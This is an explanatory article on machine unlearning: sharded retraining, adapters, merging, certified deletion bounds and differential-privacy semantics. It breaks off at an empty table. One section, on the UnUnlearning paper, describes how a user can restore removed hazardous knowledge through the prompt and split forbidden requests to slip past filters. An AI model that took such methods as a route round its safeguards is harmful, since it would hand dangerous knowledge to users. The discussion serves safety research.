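The ImageNet loss is measured in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's first five guesses. A single model reached 92.87%. The separate models learn badly because each trains on a twentieth of the data, which leaves few examples of each of the 1,000 classes. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four points.

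With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but, as *SoK* (2026) notes, each model has less data and the developer has more models to train and maintain. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, accuracy fell noticeably with more than 20 shards, even on simple tasks.

The speed-ups are far below 30 because a batch of deletions usually hits several shards. Bourtoule and colleagues consider this acceptable because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggests that real requests affect only about one record in a million.

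### Sixty deletions in twenty shards

How many shards does a batch of *K* random deletions touch? Each deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so all *K* miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The shard needs retraining in every other case. Adding up over all the shards gives the expected number that need retraining:

*S* · (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*).

One deletion affects exactly one shard. With 20 shards, the 8 deletions from the shopping records affect 6.7 shards on average. Sharding alone would therefore give a speed-up of about 3, and slicing accounts for the rest of the speed-up. The 39 deletions from ImageNet affect 17.3 shards on average, so sharding alone saves very little retraining.

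Suppose the developer who has found 60 of the 100 hazardous documents built the language model as a committee of 20 models, each trained on a random shard of the data. Deleting the 60 documents would affect 20 · (1 − 0.95^60) shards, or about 19, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. Slicing wouldn't help much, because a typical shard contains three of the 60 documents, and training has to restart before the earliest one. With many slices, that means repeating about 90% of the shard's training. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three deletions per shard, which is the average here. Handling the 60 requests one at a time, without slicing, would take about as much computation as three full trainings. That is much less than 60 full retrainings, but more than the one needed to handle the whole batch together.

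The same formula applies to the 40 documents that the developer missed. They lie in 20 · (1 − 0.95^40), or about 17, of the 20 shards, so even after a flawless deletion, that many models have trained on at least one document that teaches the hazardous fact. A typical shard has two of these documents in a twentieth of the data, so they are as common there as in the whole collection. Exact deletion does nothing to prevent a model from learning the fact from two documents, and whether it does learn it depends on the model and the fact.

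Random sharding is the worst case for the amount of retraining. If the developer knows in advance which records people are likely to withdraw, it can put them together in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, one with a much higher rate of deletion requests than the others. Sorting the records by their probability of deletion reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Similarly, a developer who kept each publisher's documents in one shard could delete 60 documents from one publisher by retraining one model. The 40 missed documents would stay in their shards. Sorting by topic might catch some of them, but only if the developer dropped the whole topic.

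### Adapters that the developer can switch off

With 20 shards, SISA would require training 20 large language models from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive at that scale. Researchers have therefore moved the sharding to fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. They keep the pretrained model, here called the base model, fixed and train only a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, on each shard. *SAFE* (2023) used this method for image classifiers and could train on hundreds of shards in under ten minutes on one graphics processor.

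*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) extended sharded retraining to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The method uses LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix of the base model. It divides each shard into slices and assigns the slices to different layers. The adapter in the top layer trains on slice 1. The adapter in the next layer down then trains on slices 1 and 2 while the first stays frozen, and so on. If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the adapters for slices 1 and 2 do not depend on it, so the developer can switch off the adapters from slice 3 onward and keep the system running without retraining.

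A deletion from slice 1 would disable the whole stack, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, four copies are enough to put each slice first once: 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. After a further deletion from slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 copy still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4. The developer retrains from scratch only when some shard has no working copy left. In a test of 1,000 deletions on small photographs, SISA took 2.8 times as long as this method, and retraining after each request took 25 times as long.

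Switching adapters off is exact in a weaker sense than retraining. No parameter in use depends on the deleted record, but the system also loses what it learned from other people's records in the same slice, and sometimes in later ones. Its distribution therefore differs from that of a system trained on the entire retain set. An observer who can see which adapters are off also learns that someone deleted a record from that slice. The system matches the retrained model again only when the developer retrains.

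The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. In their problem setting, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that no deletion request concerns the pretraining data.

### Merging and subtracting

A committee has to store and run many models. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, combine them into one. Their unit of deletion is a task, for instance all the posts of one user. Starting from a base model *M*₀, the developer fine-tunes a separate copy *M*ᵢ for each task, takes the difference τᵢ = *M*ᵢ − *M*₀, and adds all the differences to the base:

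merged model = *M*₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T.

To delete task 2, the developer subtracts τ₂. This leaves the merged model that the other tasks alone would have produced, because no task's difference depends on any other task. The developer doesn't have to store the differences, since fine-tuning on task 2 again reproduces τ₂ if the second run repeats the first exactly, with the same random numbers, software and hardware. Rerunning the fine-tuning also requires the original data, so exact deletion is impossible if someone has already erased the user's posts and nobody kept τ₂.

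Simple merging damages the model when there are many tasks. With 200 tasks, each containing questions about one invented author, the merged model did no better than the untrained base. Earlier researchers repaired this damage with masks, which select the parameters that matter for each task, but they computed each mask from the merged model. Every mask then depends on every task, so deleting one of 500 tasks means fine-tuning on the other 499 again. Kuo and colleagues found this failure of isolation, which also occurs in *IDSISA*, in several popular merging methods. Grouping the tasks by similarity also breaks isolation, because removing one task can change the groups.

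Their own method assigns every parameter a random plus or minus sign before training begins. Fine-tuning can move a parameter only in the direction of its sign, and each task's mask marks the parameters that moved, so the mask depends only on that task's data and the random signs. The method restored performance on the 200 invented authors to 99%. If users withdraw one at a time until all 500 tasks are gone, it needs about 500 single-task rounds of fine-tuning, compared with about 125,000 if the developer retrains on all the remaining tasks after each withdrawal.

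The special procedure again produces the reference model, in this case by summing separately tuned models. Kuo and colleagues write that exact unlearning cannot apply to a starting model that came from some other training method, such as a pretrained model.

### Experts for whole datasets

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a larger system for organisations that want to contribute data to a language model without handing the data over. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token (a word or a piece of one). One expert comes from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies this public expert, trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of its own data while everything else in the public model stays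 frozen, and shares only the resulting parameters. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters.

When an owner withdraws, its expert and that expert's row in the router are removed. Because each expert was trained alongside only the frozen public expert, not other owners' experts, the remaining model is the same as if the owner had never joined, and no retraining is needed.

This argument fails if the developer takes an optional final step to improve the router. In that step, each owner picks out public documents that resemble its private data, and the developer tunes all the router's rows together on these documents. The other experts' rows then depend on a selection that the withdrawn owner made using its private data, so an exact deletion would have to repeat the tuning without that selection. Skipping the step lowers the average score over 31 tests only slightly, from 52.4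 to 51.3. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a similar complication in a system that averages some of its experts' layers, where removing an expert perfectly also requires taking its contribution out of the average.

FlexOlmo's guarantee covers the owner's closed dataset as a whole. To remove one person's document, the owner must retrain its expert without that document. Public data can't be removed by dropping an expert, because every other expert started as a copy of the public one.

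### The base model stays

In all three of these methods, "retrained" means tuned again from the same base. If *B* is the base model and *A*(*B*, *D*) is the result of tuning it on the data *D*, exact deletion makes the model's distribution equal to that of *A*(*B*, retain set). Both models in this comparison start from *B*, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything *B* had already learned. For example, the 100 hazardous documents might all have been in the fine-tuning data, and the developer might have found and deleted every one. If a textbook in the pretraining data contained the same fact, the retrained model could still reproduce it, and so could a model that matches the retrained one exactly.

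The deleted records may even have been in the pretraining data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) tests ways of auditing deletion by fine-tuning a base model twice, once with the forget set and once without. Both the forget set and the retain set come from texts that two benchmarks label as likely parts of the base model's pretraining data. The retrained model, which serves as the reference, was therefore probably pretrained on the "deleted" texts, and the paper states that they are excluded only from the fine-tuning. In *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026), the fixed part is an encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. The encoder's documentation lists the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange among its pretraining sources, but the overlap with the data in the deletion experiments is unknown.

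Bourtoule and colleagues identified this problem early, but it also affects some of their own results. One of their objections to the certified method of Guo and colleagues was that, for anything more complex than a linear model, it relied on networks pretrained on public data "for which no guarantees are provided". Later in the same paper, they start every shard from a network pretrained on ImageNet to reduce their own loss of accuracy. With ten shards, this reduced the loss on a different set of photographs to about 4 points, and to less than 1 point in top-5 accuracy.

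They did so because a small shard has too little data to train a capable model from scratch, but enough to adapt one that is already capable. When Kuo and colleagues replaced a base model of 70 million parameters with one of 700 million, their accuracy at assigning Reddit comments to forums rose from 29% to 78%. In tests by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.3% on a broad exam of general knowledge before any fine-tuning and 43.6% after it, so nearly all of that knowledge came from the base model. A stronger base model reduces the accuracy lost to sharding, but it also means that the guarantee applies to a smaller share of the model's knowledge.

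For FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues filtered news articles out of the public data and trained a separate expert on them. On a test of writing news, the complete model scored 80.7 and the public model alone scored 76.0. Removing the news expert therefore lowers the score, but most of the ability never depended on that expert. They also gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and counted how many the models could continue almost word for word. The public model, which had never trained on that dataset, continued 0.1% of them, compared with 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. Shi and colleagues think these texts have predictable continuations.

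### Deletion from pretraining data

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* notes that exact methods typically need their own training procedure, so it is too late to use them to delete pretraining data from existing foundation models. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that prepare for deletion during training mostly address further training of an existing base model.

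The largest exact match comes from a method without shards. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs which examples were in each small batch during training, along with the random seed and the learning rate. To delete examples, the system returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and replays the run from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank of zero weight. On Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separately run reference in every bit of every parameter. The reference has to contain the same blanks. In tests on a smaller model, removing the blanks and packing the remaining examples into full batches, as ordinary retraining would, gave different parameters each time.

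Replay saves little computation when the deleted examples are scattered. If *m* of them lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the system has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average. That is half the run for one example and 98% for the developer's 60 documents. The log in these experiments also starts at a published checkpoint of Pythia, so the original pretraining is again part of the fixed base, and the guarantee covers only the later training.

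Several projects in 2026 built removal into pretraining, but gave up exactness to do so. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. Each article has its own small group of neurons, which tends to absorb information specific to that article, while facts shared by several articles collect in a common backbone. Disabling an article's neurons removes the knowledge that only that article supplied. The resulting model closely matches one retrained without the article, and like the retrained model, it keeps facts that related articles also contain. However, this match is measured rather than guaranteed, because the deleted article helped train the backbone, which remains in the model.

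In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) work with whole subjects, such as virology or cybersecurity. Their network has a core and one small module for each sensitive subject. Training on a batch of virology papers always updates the virology module and, in their main experiment, also updates the core half of the time. Switching off the module therefore can't remove every trace of the papers, but in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the result came close to a model trained without the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, but similar traces remain in the other parameters. After removing the experts, the developer has to apply an ordinary, uncertified unlearning method to those traces.

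An inexact method of this kind may still be the better choice for the developer with the 40 missed documents. Roland and colleagues also tested the case where only some of the documents on a subject are labelled. Filtering then removes the labelled documents and trains on the rest, which is equivalent to exact deletion of the 60 documents. Switching off the module removed the capability far more thoroughly than filtering did.

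## Why is "as if never trained on it" different from "does not know it"?

Even a perfect deletion can leave some of a capability in place, as with the filtering that Roland and colleagues tested. A certificate limits how far the model after deletion can differ from a retrained one. So if retrained models answer questions about the hazardous fact correctly, the certified model must answer them correctly about as often.

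### From closeness to correct answers

Given one question about the hazardous fact and a rule for marking the answer, the models that answer correctly form a set, so the epsilon-delta inequality applies to the event "the model answers correctly" as it does to any other. If the answers are partly random, the event includes that randomness too, and the inequality still holds because the unlearned and retrained models use the same random procedure to answer.

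Let *p* be the probability that the retrained model answers correctly and *q* the probability that the unlearned model does. The inequality and its reverse give

*q* ≤ e^ε · *p* + δ  and  *q* ≥ (*p* − δ)/e^ε.

Both must also hold for the opposite event, a wrong answer, which has probability 1 − *p* for the retrained model and 1 − *q* for the unlearned one:

1 − *q* ≤ e^ε · (1 − *p*) + δ  and  1 − *q* ≥ (1 − *p* − δ)/e^ε.

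Suppose *p* is 0.7 and δ is 10^-5. At ε = 0.1, the first pair puts *q*, the unlearned model's probability of answering correctly, between 0.633 and 0.774. The second pair puts the probability of a wrong answer between 0.271 and 0.332, which narrows the range for *q* to 0.668 to 0.729. At ε = 1, the first pair gives the lower limit on *q*, 0.26, and the second gives the upper limit, 0.89.

The same calculation for other values of *p*, again with δ = 10^-5, gives these limits on *q*:

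| Retrained model answers correctly | Unlearned model, ε = 0.1 | Unlearned model, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| never | at most 0.00001 | at most 0.00001 |
| 0.25 (a guess among four options) | 0.23 to 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.26 to 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 to 0.991 | 0.973 to 0.996 |
| always | at least 0.99999 | at least 0.99999 |

In the last row, ε makes no difference. If every retrained model answers correctly, a wrong answer has probability zero under retraining, so the unlearned model can answer wrongly with probability at most δ. Even a certificate with ε = 5, which hardly protects anyone's privacy, requires the unlearned model to answer correctly with probability at least 1 − δ.

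A value of 0.7 for *p* can describe two situations. Seven in ten training runs might produce a model that has learned the fact and always answers correctly, while the other three produce a model that never does. Or every run might produce a model that answers correctly 70% of the time. In the second situation, the certificate is much stricter than the table suggests. Every retrained model belongs to the set of models that answer correctly 70% of the time, so the unlearned model must also belong to it, except with probability δ.

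Now suppose that the 40 documents the developer missed are enough to teach every retrained model the fact, but the developer delivers a model that never answers correctly. The retrained model gives the correct answer with probability 1 and the delivered model with probability 0, so the inequality can hold only if δ is at least 1. The delivered model therefore cannot have a valid certificate of closeness to the retrained model. It fails the test of unlearning even though it satisfies someone who wanted the hazardous knowledge gone.

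This conclusion depends on which reference model the certificate uses. Under the looser definition of Koloskova and colleagues, the reference may be any procedure that has no access to the forget set, so a model with all its parameters set to zero passes, and it knows nothing. More usefully, the developer can follow a certified deletion with a suppression step that relies only on a written description of the hazardous topic. A step that works on the model alone can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the result is still close to a retrained model that has gone through the same suppression. The certificate still holds, but any ignorance comes from the suppression and needs its own evidence. This argument fails if the suppression step trains on the 60 deleted documents, as many empirical methods would, because the procedure then uses the forget set again.

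### A secret found only in the forget set

In some cases the certificate does guarantee ignorance. Suppose one of the deleted records contains a cryptographic key made of 128 random bits, and nothing else in the training data depends on it. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. However capable the retrained model is, it has never received any information about this one, so its chance of producing the right key, averaged over all the keys there could have been, is one in 3.4 × 10^38. The first inequality then gives

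*q* ≤ e^ε · 2^-128 + δ,

which is practically equal to δ. An attacker who has the model's parameters and makes a billion guesses does no better, because a billion guesses would still almost certainly fail against the retrained model. That whole attack counts as a single event, and its probability of success against the unlearned model is again at most about δ.

The remaining risk therefore lies entirely in δ, which is easy to overlook because it is so small. With δ = 10^-5, a deletion procedure could return the original model, key included, in one run out of 100,000 and still meet the guarantee. Methods that add Gaussian noise fail less abruptly, since in their rare bad draws the ratio of probabilities usually rises only somewhat above e^ε. But ε and δ alone don't rule out abrupt failure, and a company that handled 100,000 requests with a procedure that fails this way could expect to expose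 one person completely.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, found that when an organisation publishes results from a dataset of *n* records, the guarantee is meaningful if δ is below about ε²/*n*. For a million records and ε = 1, that is 10^-6, ten times stricter than a δ of 10^-5. They illustrate the danger with a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. Each person faces a risk of only 1/*n*, but somebody's record is always published. Their threshold is for private releases, not deletions, though the same arithmetic applies whenever many people each face a small risk. With exact unlearning, δ is zero and the attacker can only guess blindly.

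Most personal information is easier to guess than a random key. If a deleted record contained a diagnosis with two equally likely values, a retrained model would be right half the time, and at ε = 1 the certificate allows the unlearned model to be right up to 82% of the time. If age, address and occupation already predict the diagnosis well, a retrained model may reach 82% without the deleted record. How much a certificate limits what the model knows therefore depends on how well the remaining data predict the deleted data. They don't help predict a random key, but they can make a step in making a toxin almost fully predictable, because the laws of chemistry restrict what the step can be and several people have probably written it down.

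### Dalenius's definition and Dwork's proof

Statisticians met this gap long before anyone tried to delete data from a model. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius wrote that published statistics disclose something about a person if they make it possible to determine a value for that person "more accurately than is possible without access" to the statistics (quoted in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 2022). Computer scientists later turned this into the goal that nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dalenius himself didn't expect a statistical office to achieve that, and admitted that eliminating disclosure is "not operationally feasible" (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017).

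Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) presents a proof, found jointly with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet the goal. Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up that average and work out Gross's height. Without the database, the remark would have told them very little.

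The general proof uses the database's answers, *w*, as an encryption key. A database is useful only if people can learn something from it that they didn't already know. Someone who knows the data takes a person's secret, written as a string of bits, and scrambles it with random-looking bits computed from *w*. If the secret is 1011 and the bits from *w* are 0110, writing 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they agree gives 1101. This result reveals almost nothing without *w*, because any secret of that length is about equally likely. Anyone who can query the database learns *w*, recomputes 0110 and recovers 1011. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, since error-correcting methods can extract the same bits from slightly different versions of *w*.

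The proof can assume such a helpful accomplice, even though one sounds artificial, because it only has to show that no method can protect against every possible piece of outside information. The height example shows that some harmful information is ordinary. Encryption doesn't face this obstacle, because the recipient of a message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a database, the person who uses it and the person who misuses it may be the same, with the same access.

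For unlearning, the most important feature of the proof is that someone can learn Terry Gross's height whether or not she is in the database. Similarly, a retrained model has never used the deleted records, but if it is useful, it can still reveal something about the person who asked for deletion. If "forgetting Terry Gross" meant that the model must not help anyone learn anything about her, even retraining from scratch would fail.

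Dwork responded by replacing the absolute promise with a relative one. Differential privacy makes any given disclosure about as likely with a person's record as without it. She concedes that a disclosure that is bad for a person can still occur, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it". Ginart and colleagues likewise defined deletion by comparison with a model that was never trained on the record.

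Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that knows nothing about the link between smoking and lung disease until it reads a clinical study. It then raises its premiums for smokers, including Alice. The study has greatly changed the insurer's opinion of Alice, and would have done so even if she had never taken part.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith also state precisely what differential privacy does promise Alice. They represent the insurer's beliefs as a probability for every possible dataset, which the insurer updates by Bayes' rule after reading the results. They then compare two sets of beliefs that the insurer might hold afterwards, one if the study used Alice's record and one if it used a default entry in its place. They don't compare the insurer's beliefs before and after the study, because the smoking example would fail that test. When δ is zero, the two sets of beliefs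 differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The exponent contains a 2 because Bayes' rule divides one quantity by another, and each can change by a factor of up to e^ε.

Suppose the study raises the insurer's estimate of Alice's risk from 5% to 15%, and the study was differentially private with ε = 0.1. Without Alice's record, the estimate would have been between about 12% and 18%. The guarantee does not limit the rise from 5% to 15%, which is what increases Alice's premium.

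### Cause and correlation

Tschantz and colleagues explain the relative promise as a statement about causes. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey on a genetic disease. Byron inherits half his genes from Ada, so his answer also gives information about her, and she worries that the results could draw on two records about her health.

Whether she is right depends on what it means to compare results "when Ada's answer is yes" with results "when Ada's answer is no". One way is to look at all the situations in which her answer would be yes and all those in which it would be no. Byron's answer also tends to differ between these two groups, so the results can differ by more than e^ε. The other way is to intervene. Someone changes Ada's entry in the database from no to yes and leaves every other entry alone. Then only one record differs, and for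 a guarantee with δ = 0

Pr[result | do(Ada's entry = yes)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result | do(Ada's entry = no)],

where "do" marks an intervention instead of an observation. This holds however closely the participants are related. It would be different to intervene on Ada's genes before Byron's birth. That could change both their answers and so affect the results twice, by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Tschantz and colleagues therefore separate a person's attribute, such as having the disease, from the data point that the person contributes. Differential privacy limits the effect of the data point.

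They point out that the ratio in this inequality is what medicine calls the relative risk, the probability of an outcome with a treatment divided by its probability without it. In an unlearning certificate, the treatment is training on the forget set and then deleting it, and the control is never training on it. The certificate keeps the relative risk of every outcome close to 1, so it limits the causal effect of the deleted records. The model may still be strongly correlated with what those records contained, because similar records remain in the training data.

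Ada is worse off with deletion than in the private survey. The survey also limits the influence of Byron's record, so if nobody else in it is related to them, her health can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(2ε). An unlearning certificate does not limit the influence of the records that remain. A nearest-neighbour classifier can unlearn a record exactly, with ε and δ both zero, by erasing it, but it still stores every other record in full. After the operator erases Ada's record, anyone who can read the stored data can still see Byron's diagnosis and draw conclusions about his mother.

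In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy implicitly requires people's records to be independent, and that such correlations undermine it. Mittal's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* described an attack of this kind in 2016, which he carried out with Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. Friends tend to visit the same places, so the attackers could infer where a particular user had been by combining the list of friendships with differentially private answers to questions about locations. The three researchers proposed adding more noise when people's records depend more strongly on each other. This works only if the operator knows the strength of the dependence or overestimates it.

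Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that the guarantee needs no assumption of independence because it was never meant to keep facts about a person secret. It covers the data that come from each person, not all the data about them. People share part of their genome with relatives, so in his view a person's genome isn't entirely their own secret. Mittal answered that correlated records are normal in social, communication and genetic data, and that system designers often apply differential privacy to such data without considering whether the correlations could reveal the secrets they mean to protect.

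McSherry is right about the mathematics, as the analysis by Tschantz and colleagues confirms, and Mittal had stopped disputing it by the end of the exchange. Mittal's practical complaint still stands, and it also applies to deletion. A person who asks a company to delete their data may be thinking of facts about themselves, while the company deletes records that came from them. The equivalent of Mittal's extra noise would be a larger forget set that also includes the records of relatives and friends. But McSherry had already asked whether anyone has a right to suppress a relative's contribution, and Byron may want his record to stay.

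Which meaning of privacy matters depends on the reason for the request. Bogen and colleagues observe that retraining may be enough for people who object because a company used their data without consent. It may not matter to them that the model can still guess things about them from data that others agreed to share. Other requests concern the guesses themselves. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. Deleting the records the person supplied doesn't address those inferred facts.

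### How knowledge survives a perfect deletion

Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which the training records contain directly, from latent information, the patterns a model learns across many records and can use to produce outputs that no record contains. Retraining removes the observed information in the forget set. It may also weaken some latent information, but this isn't guaranteed, because nobody fully understands how the two kinds of information are related.

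Observed information survives if other records contain it. These may be exact copies, like a document that appears on several websites, or paraphrases, translations, summaries and quotations. The 40 missed documents in the running example are one case, and anything a fixed base model learned before the deletable training began is another. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse images, but they include personal photographs in which the character appears, for instance from Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw something that a court might consider too similar to the original. This is one character and one model, but it shows directly what a "retrained" model can do, because CommonCanvas was never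 trained on the unlicensed images.

A model can also use related facts to infer something that no remaining record states. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer removes a person's records by retraining from scratch, but the training data still include many similar people. A user then types in what is publicly known about the person, such as their age and address. The model combines this with what it learned from the others and reveals something about the person's health, much as the insurer in the smoking study drew its conclusion.

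Another of their examples is weaker. They note that a model may generate a particular phone number after all the records containing it are gone, because it knows what phone numbers look like. But a model that produces random numbers in the right format will sometimes hit a real one. It knows the number only if it can connect it with its owner more often than chance allows. A phone number is closer to the random key than to the health example, unless it follows from something else in the data, such as an employer's numbering scheme.

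Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use a small set of definitions to show why a developer can't simply remove the related facts too. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept "tiger" to stop a model from reasoning about tigers. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", which are all it needs to reconstruct the concept. If the developer removes "big" and "striped" as well, the model can no longer reason about zebras, which the developer didn't want to remove. Similarly, a developer may want a model to help with school chemistry but not with bombs, although both involve much of the same chemistry.

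The knowledge can also come back through the prompt. Language models can perform a task from a description given while they are in use, without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A user who writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat has restored the missing concept for the length of the conversation. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. They write it as

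*M*(*X*) ≈ *M′*(prompt + *X*),

where *M* is the original model, *M′* the model after unlearning and *X* the forbidden material. With the right prompt, the second model behaves like the first. In their main example, a developer removes every text that uses the word "bomb", so the model doesn't know what the word means. The user describes a substance with the properties of an explosive under another name, and the model derives a recipe from the chemistry it still has. Exact unlearning can't prevent this, since a model that never saw the deleted texts is in the same position.

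*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this works or how much a user has to supply. The danger depends heavily on that amount. A prompt that restores the random key would have to contain the key, so the model would only repeat what the user already had. A user who has to paste in a complete recipe gains little more. The danger is greatest where a short description is easy to write and the model adds the difficult parts. Shumailov and colleagues also count retrievable documents as part of a model's knowledge, so a model connected to a search engine may find the missing text itself, in which case the user needs no expertise.

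The inequality also covers these cases, because the event can be "the model answers correctly after reading this page of a textbook". Suppose retrained models answer correctly 10% of the time unaided and 95% of the time with the page in the prompt. After exact unlearning, the model has the same two success rates. So saying that a model doesn't know a fact makes little sense without specifying what the prompt may contain and which tools the model can use.

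Shumailov and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to keep dangerous content out of a model's answers also has to filter its inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to be reliable, because a user can split a forbidden request into questions that look harmless one at a time, and a refusal can itself reveal which of several recipes is the dangerous one. Filters also have to recognise what they block. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man images probably has to learn what Spider-Man looks like. The system around the model therefore has to keep that information even if the model has lost it.

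### Deleting every source

A longer forget set might solve some of these problems. If the developer also found and added the 40 missed documents, every paraphrase, and every text from which the model could infer the fact, the retrained model would not know it. A certificate would then ensure that the unlearned model didn't either.

This is correct, but even with a complete list the developer needs a small ε. If the retrained model can only guess on a question with four options, the unlearned model is right at most 28% of the time at ε = 0.1, but that limit rises to 68% at ε = 1. A user can also reintroduce the knowledge through the prompt.

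The certificate holds for any list of documents the developer chooses to delete. With a method such as sharded retraining, the developer gets ε = δ = 0 for deleting the 60 documents, all 100, or 60 soup recipes. All three certificates are equally valid, and ε and δ don't indicate that only one of the lists was complete. The proof takes the division into a forget set and a retain set as given. It can't show that the division was a good one, because the inequality has no term for the fact or the topic.

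Listing all the training data to remove is hard even when the target is narrow. Bogen and colleagues consider a person who wants their photographs removed from the training data of an image generator. The developer would need software to find the person's face among a huge number of images, and such software makes mistakes. Someone also has to decide whether to include family photographs with other people in them, or holiday pictures in which the person walks past in the background. Removing a character such as Spider-Man is even harder. A list of all copyrighted images of him would leave out photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. A list that also covered comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might prevent the model from drawing him, but it would ruin the model for many other uses.

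Latent information may have no suitable forget set. No single record contains the pattern that links age and address to illness, and destroying that pattern would mean deleting most people's records. To prevent a model from working out a step in making a toxin, the forget set might have to include a large part of organic chemistry. In the extreme case, the developer deletes all the training data, and the retrained model has learned nothing.

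An incomplete list can also mislead a court. Bogen and colleagues imagine an artist who sues because a model's image looks too much like her own. The company retrains the model without her work, gets a similar image again, and argues that her work can't have been the cause. But the training data may still contain other people's copies and adaptations of her work, and the retrained model may have learned her style from them. The result shows only that the model didn't need the files on the company's list to produce a similar image. A different image wouldn't settle the case in the artist's favour either, because two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same prompt.

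A certificate can, however, help a developer discover that a list is incomplete. If no retrained model knew the hazardous fact, a certified model would know it with probability at most δ. So if the certified model correctly explains the fact in answer to a question that doesn't give it away, retrained models almost certainly have some chance of knowing it too, and the developer has learned this without retraining. The fact must be coming from the retain set or the base model. If the certified model fails to explain the fact, the developer learns much less, because the model may be a lucky draw from a distribution in which most models know the fact, or the questions may have been too easy to evade. The developer can add newly found documents to the list, then repeat the deletion and the tests, but each certificate is equally valid, so only the tests show whether the model knows less.

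## What do models retrained without the data still know?

Researchers can measure what a model would still know after a perfect deletion by training one without the data and testing it. Pretraining is expensive, so these models are small by current standards. The largest whose size is public has about seven billion parameters, and some experiments repeat only the last stage of training. Some retrained models do almost as well as the original on questions about the removed data, while others do no better than guessing. The result depends mostly on how much related text the researchers removed along with the target.

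### What a single document adds

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues define how much a model's performance on a document *x* depends on having trained on it:

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) given that *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) given that *S* does not contain *x*].

Zhang and colleagues train models on random subsets of a dataset and score each model by the share of a document's tokens it predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones. They average the scores over the choice of subset and the randomness of training, separately for models that trained on the document and models that didn't. The average for models that never trained on the document represents what survives deletion. The difference between the two averages, which they call counterfactual memorization, is what deletion removes.

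Training two models that differ only in *x* would not give a usable estimate, because random differences between runs would drown out the effect of one document. Every document would also need its own pair of models. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models yielded a score for every document. Each model had about 112 million parameters. They did this for three datasets and also tested the models on documents that none of them had trained on:

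| Dataset | Tokens predicted correctly in training documents | Tokens predicted correctly in new documents |
|---|---|---|
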